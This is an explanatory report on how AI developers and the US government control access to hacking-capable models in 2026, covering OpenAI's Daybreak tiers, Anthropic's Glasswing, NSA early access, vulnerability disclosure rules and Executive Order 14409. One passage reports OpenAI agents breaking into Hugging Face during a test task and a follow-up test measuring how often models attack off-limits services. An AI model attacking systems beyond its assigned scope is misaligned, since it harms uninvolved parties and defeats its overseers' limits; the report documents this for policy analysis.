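On 7 May OpenAI added a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a small group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites.

| Version | Who could use it | Would it write an exploit for the flaw? | Would it prepare an attack on a live website? |
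|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small vetted group | Yes | Yes, for authorised tests |

OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. The small group with access in May could therefore do more than other verified defenders mainly because the model turned down less of their work. The full version, which OpenAI released to trusted defenders on 22 June, was also better at finding and exploiting flaws.

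### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as simulated attacks. A filter outside the model normally screens requests, and the model is also trained to decline some of them. Blue removed the filter from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to decline fewer requests and to be better at some security tasks.

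OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filter and 2.0% through Blue, so approval for Blue made almost no difference to this kind of work. It may help much more with routine jobs such as analysing malicious software, which the test did not cover. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers.

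Red depends heavily on vetting. In one of OpenAI's own examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, while the other versions refused. A professional tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use the same tool without modifying it.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from attacking the wrong target. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task in a test environment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult assignment and surrounds the model with easily hacked services that are off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber, which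 OpenAI released on 5 November, did so in 0.07%.

By the end of November, the newest models had made Blue less useful. The table is based on OpenAI's help page listing what each tier includes.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Does not apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
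| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for users in a Red organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore got the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. In August OpenAI had said both tiers were open to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. OpenAI was also considering each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much harder to judge objectively than identity. It had moved some way towards the central decision-making it had objected to in April.

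Anthropic had moved in the other direction in October by letting individual researchers apply for Mythos 5.1. By late 2026 both companies were selling their main models with safeguards to everyone, giving some approved users fewer refusals, and reserving the most permissive access for selected organisations.

### Size, delay and who was left out

The two strategies differed most in the spring.

| Model | Who got it first | When the public got it |
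|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations | Never, though the comparable Fable 5 came out after 63 days, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The public, with safeguards | At once |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | A limited set of organisations, including Daybreak members | Within days, with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | A small group of Red customers | Not by the end of November |

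By September, Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is roughly ten times as many as Glasswing had in June, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview to build exploits, while Daybreak's total also includes Blue users, whose version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

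Astra is the closest OpenAI has come to giving defenders its main model first, but the head start was short. OpenAI announced the model on 3 September. It reached individual subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan a day later, according to Notebookcheck, and Amazon's cloud customers on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Even the five-day wait was well short of the two weeks that serious Glasswing flaws took to patch on average. Daybreak customers also couldn't use their version of Astra to develop exploits.

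Defenders' real advantage had to come from the safeguards on the public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could rely on such safeguards in April partly because it had been training its models to handle cyber requests safely since GPT-5.2, while Anthropic had no filter it trusted. It's hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI had better safeguards or a lower standard for them.

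Glasswing left out some important defenders. In late May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said UK banks did not have access to Mythos and called this "an issue that is very important". CX Today reports that OpenAI gave nine large UK banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is a good argument for having more than one developer decide who gets access, since a defender turned away by one can try another.

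Open-source maintainers are harder to help. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts and leaves independent maintainers to deal with what the tools find. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and Linux maintainers have to handle such findings even if they can't use the model.

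OpenAI's main answer is Patch the Planet, an initiative it founded with the security company Trail of Bits. It pays security researchers to remove duplicates and check findings and patches before they reach maintainers. In its first five days, the initiative found hundreds of issues to review, and projects merged dozens of patches. By June, more than 30 projects had committed to take part. The initiative would relieve the maintainers who join, but the number of participating projects is small compared with the 680 that had received reports from Anthropic by November.

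### What a developer gains by restricting a model

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. OpenAI released four cyber models in 2026 and hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. A restricted release can help a developer win security customers in several ways.

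The first benefit is publicity. Competitors accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, using a frightening description of Mythos Preview to make the model more desirable. The charge is plausible because models' hacking and coding skills improve together, so warning about a model's hacking ability also promotes its coding ability. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI is open to the same charge because it announced on 7 August, nearly four weeks before anyone could buy Astra, that the model might have reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk.

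Developers can also charge high prices for restricted models. After using up their free credits, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives Astra's price as $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5's. *GPT-6-Cyber* (TrustList, 2026) gives GPT-6 Cyber's as $20 and $100. At these prices, a search that reads 10 million tokens and writes one million would cost $375 with Mythos Preview, $300 with GPT-6 Cyber and $150 with Astra or Fable 5.

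GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, so it probably costs about the same to run. Its higher price may cover extra training and monitoring, or it may be what security teams are willing to pay. Anthropic more than halved its price when it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 was still restricted. A company trying to profit from limited access would have had less reason to cut its price, unless the new model was much cheaper to run.

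Free credits can create paying customers later. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, starting with US defenders short of money, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. It wanted them to use the subsidised access within six months. Credits cost a developer less than their face value if its normal prices include a profit. A utility that builds its security work around OpenAI's tools may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. But without the subsidy it might have had no such tools, so both sides could benefit.

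Both developers also sell code-scanning products built around their models, Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security. In April, OpenAI credited Codex Security with contributing to more than 3,000 fixed critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published ten weeks later, reports more than 500,000 fixed findings. The larger number covers every severity and is based on automatic checks, which probably explains most of the difference. People had marked about 70,000 findings as fixed.

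The prospect of listing their shares gives developers a further reason to show investors a growing security business. Aletihad (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing to list, though OpenAI might wait until 2027. By November, Anthropic had filed listing papers with the US securities regulator. The prospect also gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, because investors would punish a company whose model had just helped criminals shut down a hospital.

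### Security companies as customers and competitors

In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models, and the AI companies decide who gets it.

OpenAI's partner programme, which also began in June, lets approved security companies build OpenAI's models into the products and services they sell, but their customers never get direct access to the models. The initial partners included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, all of which were already in Glasswing. By September the partners had announced more than 35 products and services.

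The arrangement helps protect organisations such as hospitals through their suppliers, as IAPS advised, and leaves OpenAI with far fewer direct users to monitor. But it puts other security companies at a disadvantage. Ordinary Daybreak approval does not allow a company to use the models for its customers, so a start-up that wants to compete with CrowdStrike on equal terms has to get into the partner programme too. Joyent had a similar problem with Intel's early warnings in 2018.

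Partners also depend on a supplier that competes with them. OpenAI's Daybreak tools scan code, investigate alerts from other security products and prepare patches, which overlaps with what many partners sell. So far OpenAI hasn't kept the models from its competitors. In May it was working with Snyk and Semgrep, which both sell code-scanning tools. It could still favour its own products later, for instance by giving them a new model months before its partners.

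Access will matter less if companies without it can keep up, as Aisle claims to have done. If open-weight models remain only four to seven months behind, a company without access may lose some contracts but probably not its whole business.

### Telling a commercial motive from a protective one

Outside tests are good evidence against the claim that the danger was only marketing. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks confirmed the hacking skill of both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Such tests can also correct a developer's marketing. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. Even when tests show that a model is dangerous, they can't show that restricting it was the best response, especially as OpenAI chose to give the public a similarly skilled model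 with safeguards.

Another reply is that delay costs revenue, as Anthropic's wait before releasing Fable 5 presumably did. OpenAI also held back Astra to add safeguards, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The pause is fairly strong evidence of a protective motive, because it slowed OpenAI down and brought in no customers.

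Restricting sales costs a developer much less when its computers are already full. With spare capacity, it loses revenue from every customer it turns away, but at full capacity it may even earn more by serving only customers who pay a higher price. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Astra's limited start also gave OpenAI time to add the computing capacity that such a large model needed. A restricted release that looks cautious may therefore be partly due to a shortage of computers. Outsiders could judge this better if the developer published how much capacity it had during the restricted period.

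An alarming announcement, early access for large companies and a high price are weak evidence of a developer's motives, because a developer might choose all three either to protect people or to make money. Its decisions about whom to admit would be better evidence. OpenAI's help page says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, which is the right rule for a programme meant to protect people. To check whether OpenAI follows it, outsiders would need to know how often it turns away large customers, and whether a water utility using free credits waits longer for approval than a bank paying full price.

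How OpenAI ends a restriction also helps show whether its motive was protective or commercial. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. That fits a protective policy, since the older model was by then less exceptional, but software companies also routinely offer older products to more customers. A better test is whether OpenAI relaxes its public safeguards once a free model offers the same skill. At the end of November, it still applied its standard safeguards to GPT-5.5 for unapproved users, although anyone could download GLM-5.3. OpenAI could reasonably answer that an unskilled criminal would find ChatGPT much easier to use than a downloaded model. That argument weakens as other companies make open models easier to use, and if OpenAI kept the restriction anyway, the commercial explanation would become more likely.

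A developer may want both to protect people and to win customers, and in the first weeks of a release the two motives lead to nearly the same choices. It would start with companies such as Microsoft and Cisco whether it wanted to protect the most people or win the richest customers. The motives diverge later, over defenders who can't pay and over the work that remains after a flaw is found. A developer charges for the tokens its model uses, so it earns money from a search whether or not anyone fixes the flaws. OpenAI has set a target for how quickly defenders should use its $1 billion subsidy. If it also reported how many flaws water utilities had fixed with that money, outsiders could judge how much protection the subsidy had bought.

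## NSA and CISA: early access for agencies that attack as well as defend

A spy agency, unlike an AI company, may prefer that the flaws a model finds stay unfixed, because it can use them to break into a foreign government's computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) got Mythos Preview weeks before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend America's civilian networks.

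The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign systems, but it protects the US government's military and classified networks as well. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Before taking the post, General Joshua Rudd promised in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) to keep a "strategic balance" between these roles.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, only defends. It helps secure civilian government networks and advises the companies that run banks, power plants and other infrastructure.

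### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was in a dispute with Anthropic when Mythos Preview arrived. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to make its vendors drop Anthropic too. Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the dispute, citing two unnamed sources. One said the NSA was among the organisations that Anthropic had given access to without naming them publicly.

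Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources as saying that CISA did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what it could do. CISA still lacked access on 28 April, when Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) listed the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre among the few agencies that had it.

CISA did not get full access until about the second week of June, according to a US official and a second unnamed person cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official also said the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

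By then, about 60 of the 143 days between the Glasswing announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights had passed. CISA might not have achieved much in that time. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. But infrastructure companies often look to CISA to tell them which security work to do first, and it could have advised them better if it had tried the model itself.

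Some NSA analysts also lost access under the June export order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

### What the NSA reportedly did with it

The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* explains that the engineers were helping the agency use the model and adapt it for specialised purposes. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*,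 reports that the NSA first tested its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring attacks.

In August the New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in the networks of four foreign countries.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The NSA uses Mythos Preview | Two unnamed sources, to Axios |
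| About six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, which uses Mythos for offensive operations | Unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, to the Financial Times |
| Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran | One unnamed person, to the Financial Times |
| The NSA is testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks | Unnamed current and former officials, to the New York Times |
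| The NSA wants access to all AI models | Its deputy director, in public |

Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the Financial Times account when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared on 6 June. The two newspapers' reports make it fairly likely that the NSA is at least studying offensive uses of Mythos, but they may share sources. Neither report shows that the agency has attacked anyone with it.

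If the reports are right, the NSA probably has different terms from other members of Project Glasswing, who were supposed to test their own systems and open-source software. Hacking a foreign government would not obviously break the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, which cover domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it fits badly with a programme Anthropic presented as a way to help defenders.

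The most alarming claim turned out to be about defensive testing. Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An editor at The Economist later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood. The official said the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos on internal networks. Red teams are authorised to try to break into an organisation's systems so that it can fix the weaknesses, and even a critic of the NSA's hacking could support using Mythos for that.

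NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies had agreed to provide access, or whether any had shared an unreleased model.

### How the US government decides whether to reveal a flaw

When a US agency finds a flaw that the software's developer doesn't know about, the agency is supposed to submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, named for the interests, or "equities", that different agencies have in it. The White House published the rules in November 2017, partly because critics said major attacks had used flaws that the government had kept secret. The best-known example involved EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting Windows. After it leaked, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017,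 which disabled computers in British hospitals.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* makes disclosure the default and allows an agency to keep a flaw secret only if the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers the missing length check in Calread. The NSA submits the flaw and recommends either telling the maintainers or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object, as Wiley Connect's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains. A committee called the Equities Review Board then approves the recommendation or votes on it. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the maintainers within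 seven business days when possible.

Threatpost lists the board's members as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce, along with the CIA and the FBI. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) adds the NSA, the White House budget office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has a say, but private companies do not. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, which prepares the agendas and keeps the records. The NSA can't decide a case alone, but it has a lot of influence for an agency that loses a tool whenever the board discloses a flaw the NSA holds.

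Fagan lists four groups of interests that the board weighs: defence; intelligence and law enforcement operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. For Calread, the board would ask how many Americans use email programs that contain the library, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It would weigh the answers against what the NSA could learn by sending a malicious invitation to, say, a foreign general. It would also consider how US software companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the NSA had known about the flaw.

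The board has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It could advise some organisations, without explaining why, to block invitations with very long titles. It could also limit how the NSA uses the flaw, warn allies in secret, or tell the maintainers indirectly.

Some flaws never reach the board because the White House charter for the process exempts flaws that outside researchers have reported, misuse of a product's ordinary features, flaws that came from foreign partners, and certain sensitive operations. The exception for researchers' reports makes sense if the developer will hear about the flaw anyway. The exceptions for foreign partners and sensitive operations are more worrying, because they could cover some of the flaws an intelligence agency most wants to keep.

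The public sees very little of the result. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten were flaws from earlier years that it had reconsidered, so an initial decision to keep a flaw secret can be reversed. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. The number of flaws that agencies submitted is classified, so outsiders can't tell what share the government disclosed.

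### Whether flaws found with Mythos are covered

The rules apply when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw that is new and not public, regardless of which tool found it. On a plain reading, an NSA analyst who finds such a flaw with Mythos has to submit it. Neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether they read the rules this way.

TechTarget quotes a clause in the charter that lets non-disclosure agreements and similar deals with private partners restrict the government's decision. If the NSA's contract with Anthropic made the model's findings confidential, the agency might argue that it wasn't free to tell a software company about them. The contract could instead require the NSA to report what it finds, but outsiders can't check because the terms are secret.

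Where the NSA runs the model also affects whether Anthropic can see what it finds. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's service or installing a copy inside a government network. With the company's service, Anthropic could in principle keep logs and notice that the model had found a serious flaw in, for example, Windows. On a classified network, Anthropic might see nothing unless its engineers were working there, and even then secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling Microsoft.

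The process was also not designed to handle as many flaws as AI can find. Most Glasswing partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. If the NSA found 300 in widely used products, that would be nearly eight times as many as the government disclosed in fiscal 2023. A board of busy officials could hardly weigh each one carefully, and a backlog would keep flaws secret for longer, because the developer isn't told until the board decides. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

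### The case for and against giving the NSA early access

The best argument for giving the NSA early access is that it knows more about breaking into computers than almost anyone. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models properly. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, though he does not identify his sources for this. Testers who attack real networks may find dangers that a developer's own tests miss.

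The NSA must also defend its own networks against governments that will use similar models as soon as they can. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for US intelligence agencies not to have early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The NSA does not always want to keep the flaws it finds to itself. Healey and Daniel recall that some were so dangerous that its own hackers wanted to tell the developers.

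Unlike Microsoft or a water utility, the NSA benefits from some flaws staying unfixed. If it gets a model before software companies do, it can collect flaws they have had no chance to find. The June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. It also has the NSA's director decide which models qualify.

Better search tools make it riskier to keep a flaw secret. If a foreign government has a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw that the NSA is keeping, it has about an 11% chance of finding it within a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the chance over a year rises to about 72%. In Epoch AI's work on Firefox, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished flaw in every attempt, which suggests that such a rise is realistic for some flaws. The NSA's advantage also shrinks once the software's developer gets the same model and starts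 fixing the flaws it finds. So even if the agency cares only about national security, it should disclose flaws sooner than it did before AI. It might instead exploit each flaw quickly before somebody else finds it, which would leave users exposed in the meantime.

Keeping Mythos from the NSA would not solve this problem. The agency found flaws without AI for decades, and it could now use an open-weight model. Without Mythos, it would also lose a good way to test military networks. A more sensible rule would give CISA and the affected software companies a model no later than the NSA gets it. The NSA could still use the model to test and attack, but it would not have weeks to collect flaws that nobody else was looking for.

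### Britain's combined agency

Britain's main cyber defence body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and the public much as CISA does, but it is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The defenders can therefore draw on the spies' expertise, and it would be harder for a government to give a model to the attackers and leave out the defenders, as happened in Washington in April. But a company that reports a weakness to the NCSC is dealing with an organisation that also hacks.

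GCHQ published its own equities process in 2018. Like the American one, it presumes that vulnerabilities should be disclosed. The head of the NCSC chairs the senior committee, which gives a defender a stronger position than in the US process, where the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC head works for GCHQ, while CISA belongs to a separate department that can argue against the NSA on the board. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge outside GCHQ, also reviews how GCHQ runs the process.

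Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute. The institute belongs to Britain's science ministry, so a civilian body was involved from the start. It is unclear whether GCHQ could use the model only for tests or also in its intelligence work.

### Safeguards in force and proposed

The presumption of disclosure is the main US safeguard, but it is only a policy, which any administration could change "with the stroke of a pen", according to a critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). In May 2017, a group of senators proposed putting the process into law, but Congress later required only reports. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many of those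 the government disclosed, and how many flaws in each category fell outside the review. This lets the committees, but not the public, see whether the exceptions are growing.

Kosiba promised that people at the NSA would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law. That should help protect people from unlawful surveillance, but it does much less to protect users of flawed software, because the NSA can legally keep a flaw secret.

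The government also has a newer programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Most proposals would tighten the existing process. Mozilla wanted every flaw to go through it, with a White House official able to veto any exception. That would close the most worrying gaps, although the official would need enough staff to examine the requests. The security company Rapid7 has called for updating the process as part of a wider set of AI policies. Himes wants the Commerce Department to share responsibility for AI policy with the intelligence agencies, which would give a department with no hacking operations some influence over early access.

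An easier reform would be to publish how many flaws the government keeps secret each year and for how long, without describing them. A foreign spy would learn little from a total. If the total rose sharply after the NSA got a new model, Congress and software companies would have good reason to ask whether the agency was using its early access mainly for defence.

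## Who chooses the defenders: the 2026 US order, export directive and unpublished framework

In the spring of 2026, AI companies decided which organisations counted as defenders. The US government had no formal role in these decisions but soon wanted one. When Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power for both its existing users and the government. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day.

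### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has two main parts. Section 2 is about protecting computer systems, and section 3 is about access to new models.

Section 2(c) gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get AI security tools. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of defender the companies' programmes had mostly missed. Where appropriate, the tools can include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. CISA did not yet have full access to Mythos Preview, so it was badly placed to help others.

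Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse's first job is to coordinate who scans which software, so that five companies with the same model don't all report the same missing length check to Calread's two volunteers. It also confirms flaws, decides which ones need fixing first, and helps distribute patches.

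Section 3 allowed 60 days to set up a process for new models. Under clause (a), officials develop classified tests of hacking skill and set the threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting CISA and others, but doesn't need their agreement, even though the NSA also attacks foreign networks.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" together to receive the model next. The order does not specify who decides if they disagree about a partner.

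The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the defenders wait too. Many accounts instead describe the period as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long the partners have exclusive access to the model.

An earlier draft of the order had 90 days instead of 30, a large difference compared with the head starts measured so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. If the government had used the model alone for the first 30 of those days, other defenders would have had 113 days left, or 53 if it had done so for 90. In the earlier timeline, half of organisations have installed a patch 122 days after a flaw is discovered, so even a 30-day delay would have used up the 21-day margin. The delay does much less harm if the developer would have spent that month testing anyway, or if the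 government promptly reports the flaws it finds.

Clause (c) states that section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5, the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court. A company that the government leaves off the list of trusted partners therefore can't sue under the order.

### The export directive of 12 June

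On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5, the safeguarded public model, and Mythos 5, the version for approved defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

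The government did not explain its concern in any detail in its letter, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the government and others in the weeks before the launch, so the directive was not a punishment for refusing a review. It suggests that taking part in a review gives a developer little assurance about what the government will do next.

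Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in criticising the decision, but its complaint about the missing explanation is easy to check and doesn't depend on its view of the danger.

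The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality, which few companies that sell software by subscription have had reason to ask about.

About a week before the controls ended, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. As in a defender-first release, vetted organisations got the more dangerous version back before the public got the safer one.

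The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not have learned what to do differently from that explanation.

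### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI was the next developer to launch a frontier model, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The quotation and dates come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

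Accounts differ on how much officials controlled the list of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that officials had to approve access case by case, which would be much stronger control. The partners had exclusive access to the model for only about 12 days. The restriction may have helped the government examine the model, but it gave defenders little time to repair anything.

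### The framework that only the participants can read

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gao writes that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite final.

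Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration had decided to show the framework's details only to participating companies. The order makes the tests of hacking skill classified, but it doesn't require the government to publish the framework or to keep it secret. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and more than a month later, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

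People familiar with the meetings have disclosed some of the framework's contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two terms. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they are supposed to keep it in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. Limiting employees' use addresses a gap, because a developer's staff can otherwise use a powerful model for months before any outsider examines it.

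There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew exactly which tests counted could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign agency could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but points to a precedent for publishing the rest. For decades, US export rules have set public limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell from the limits whether the rules applied to them.

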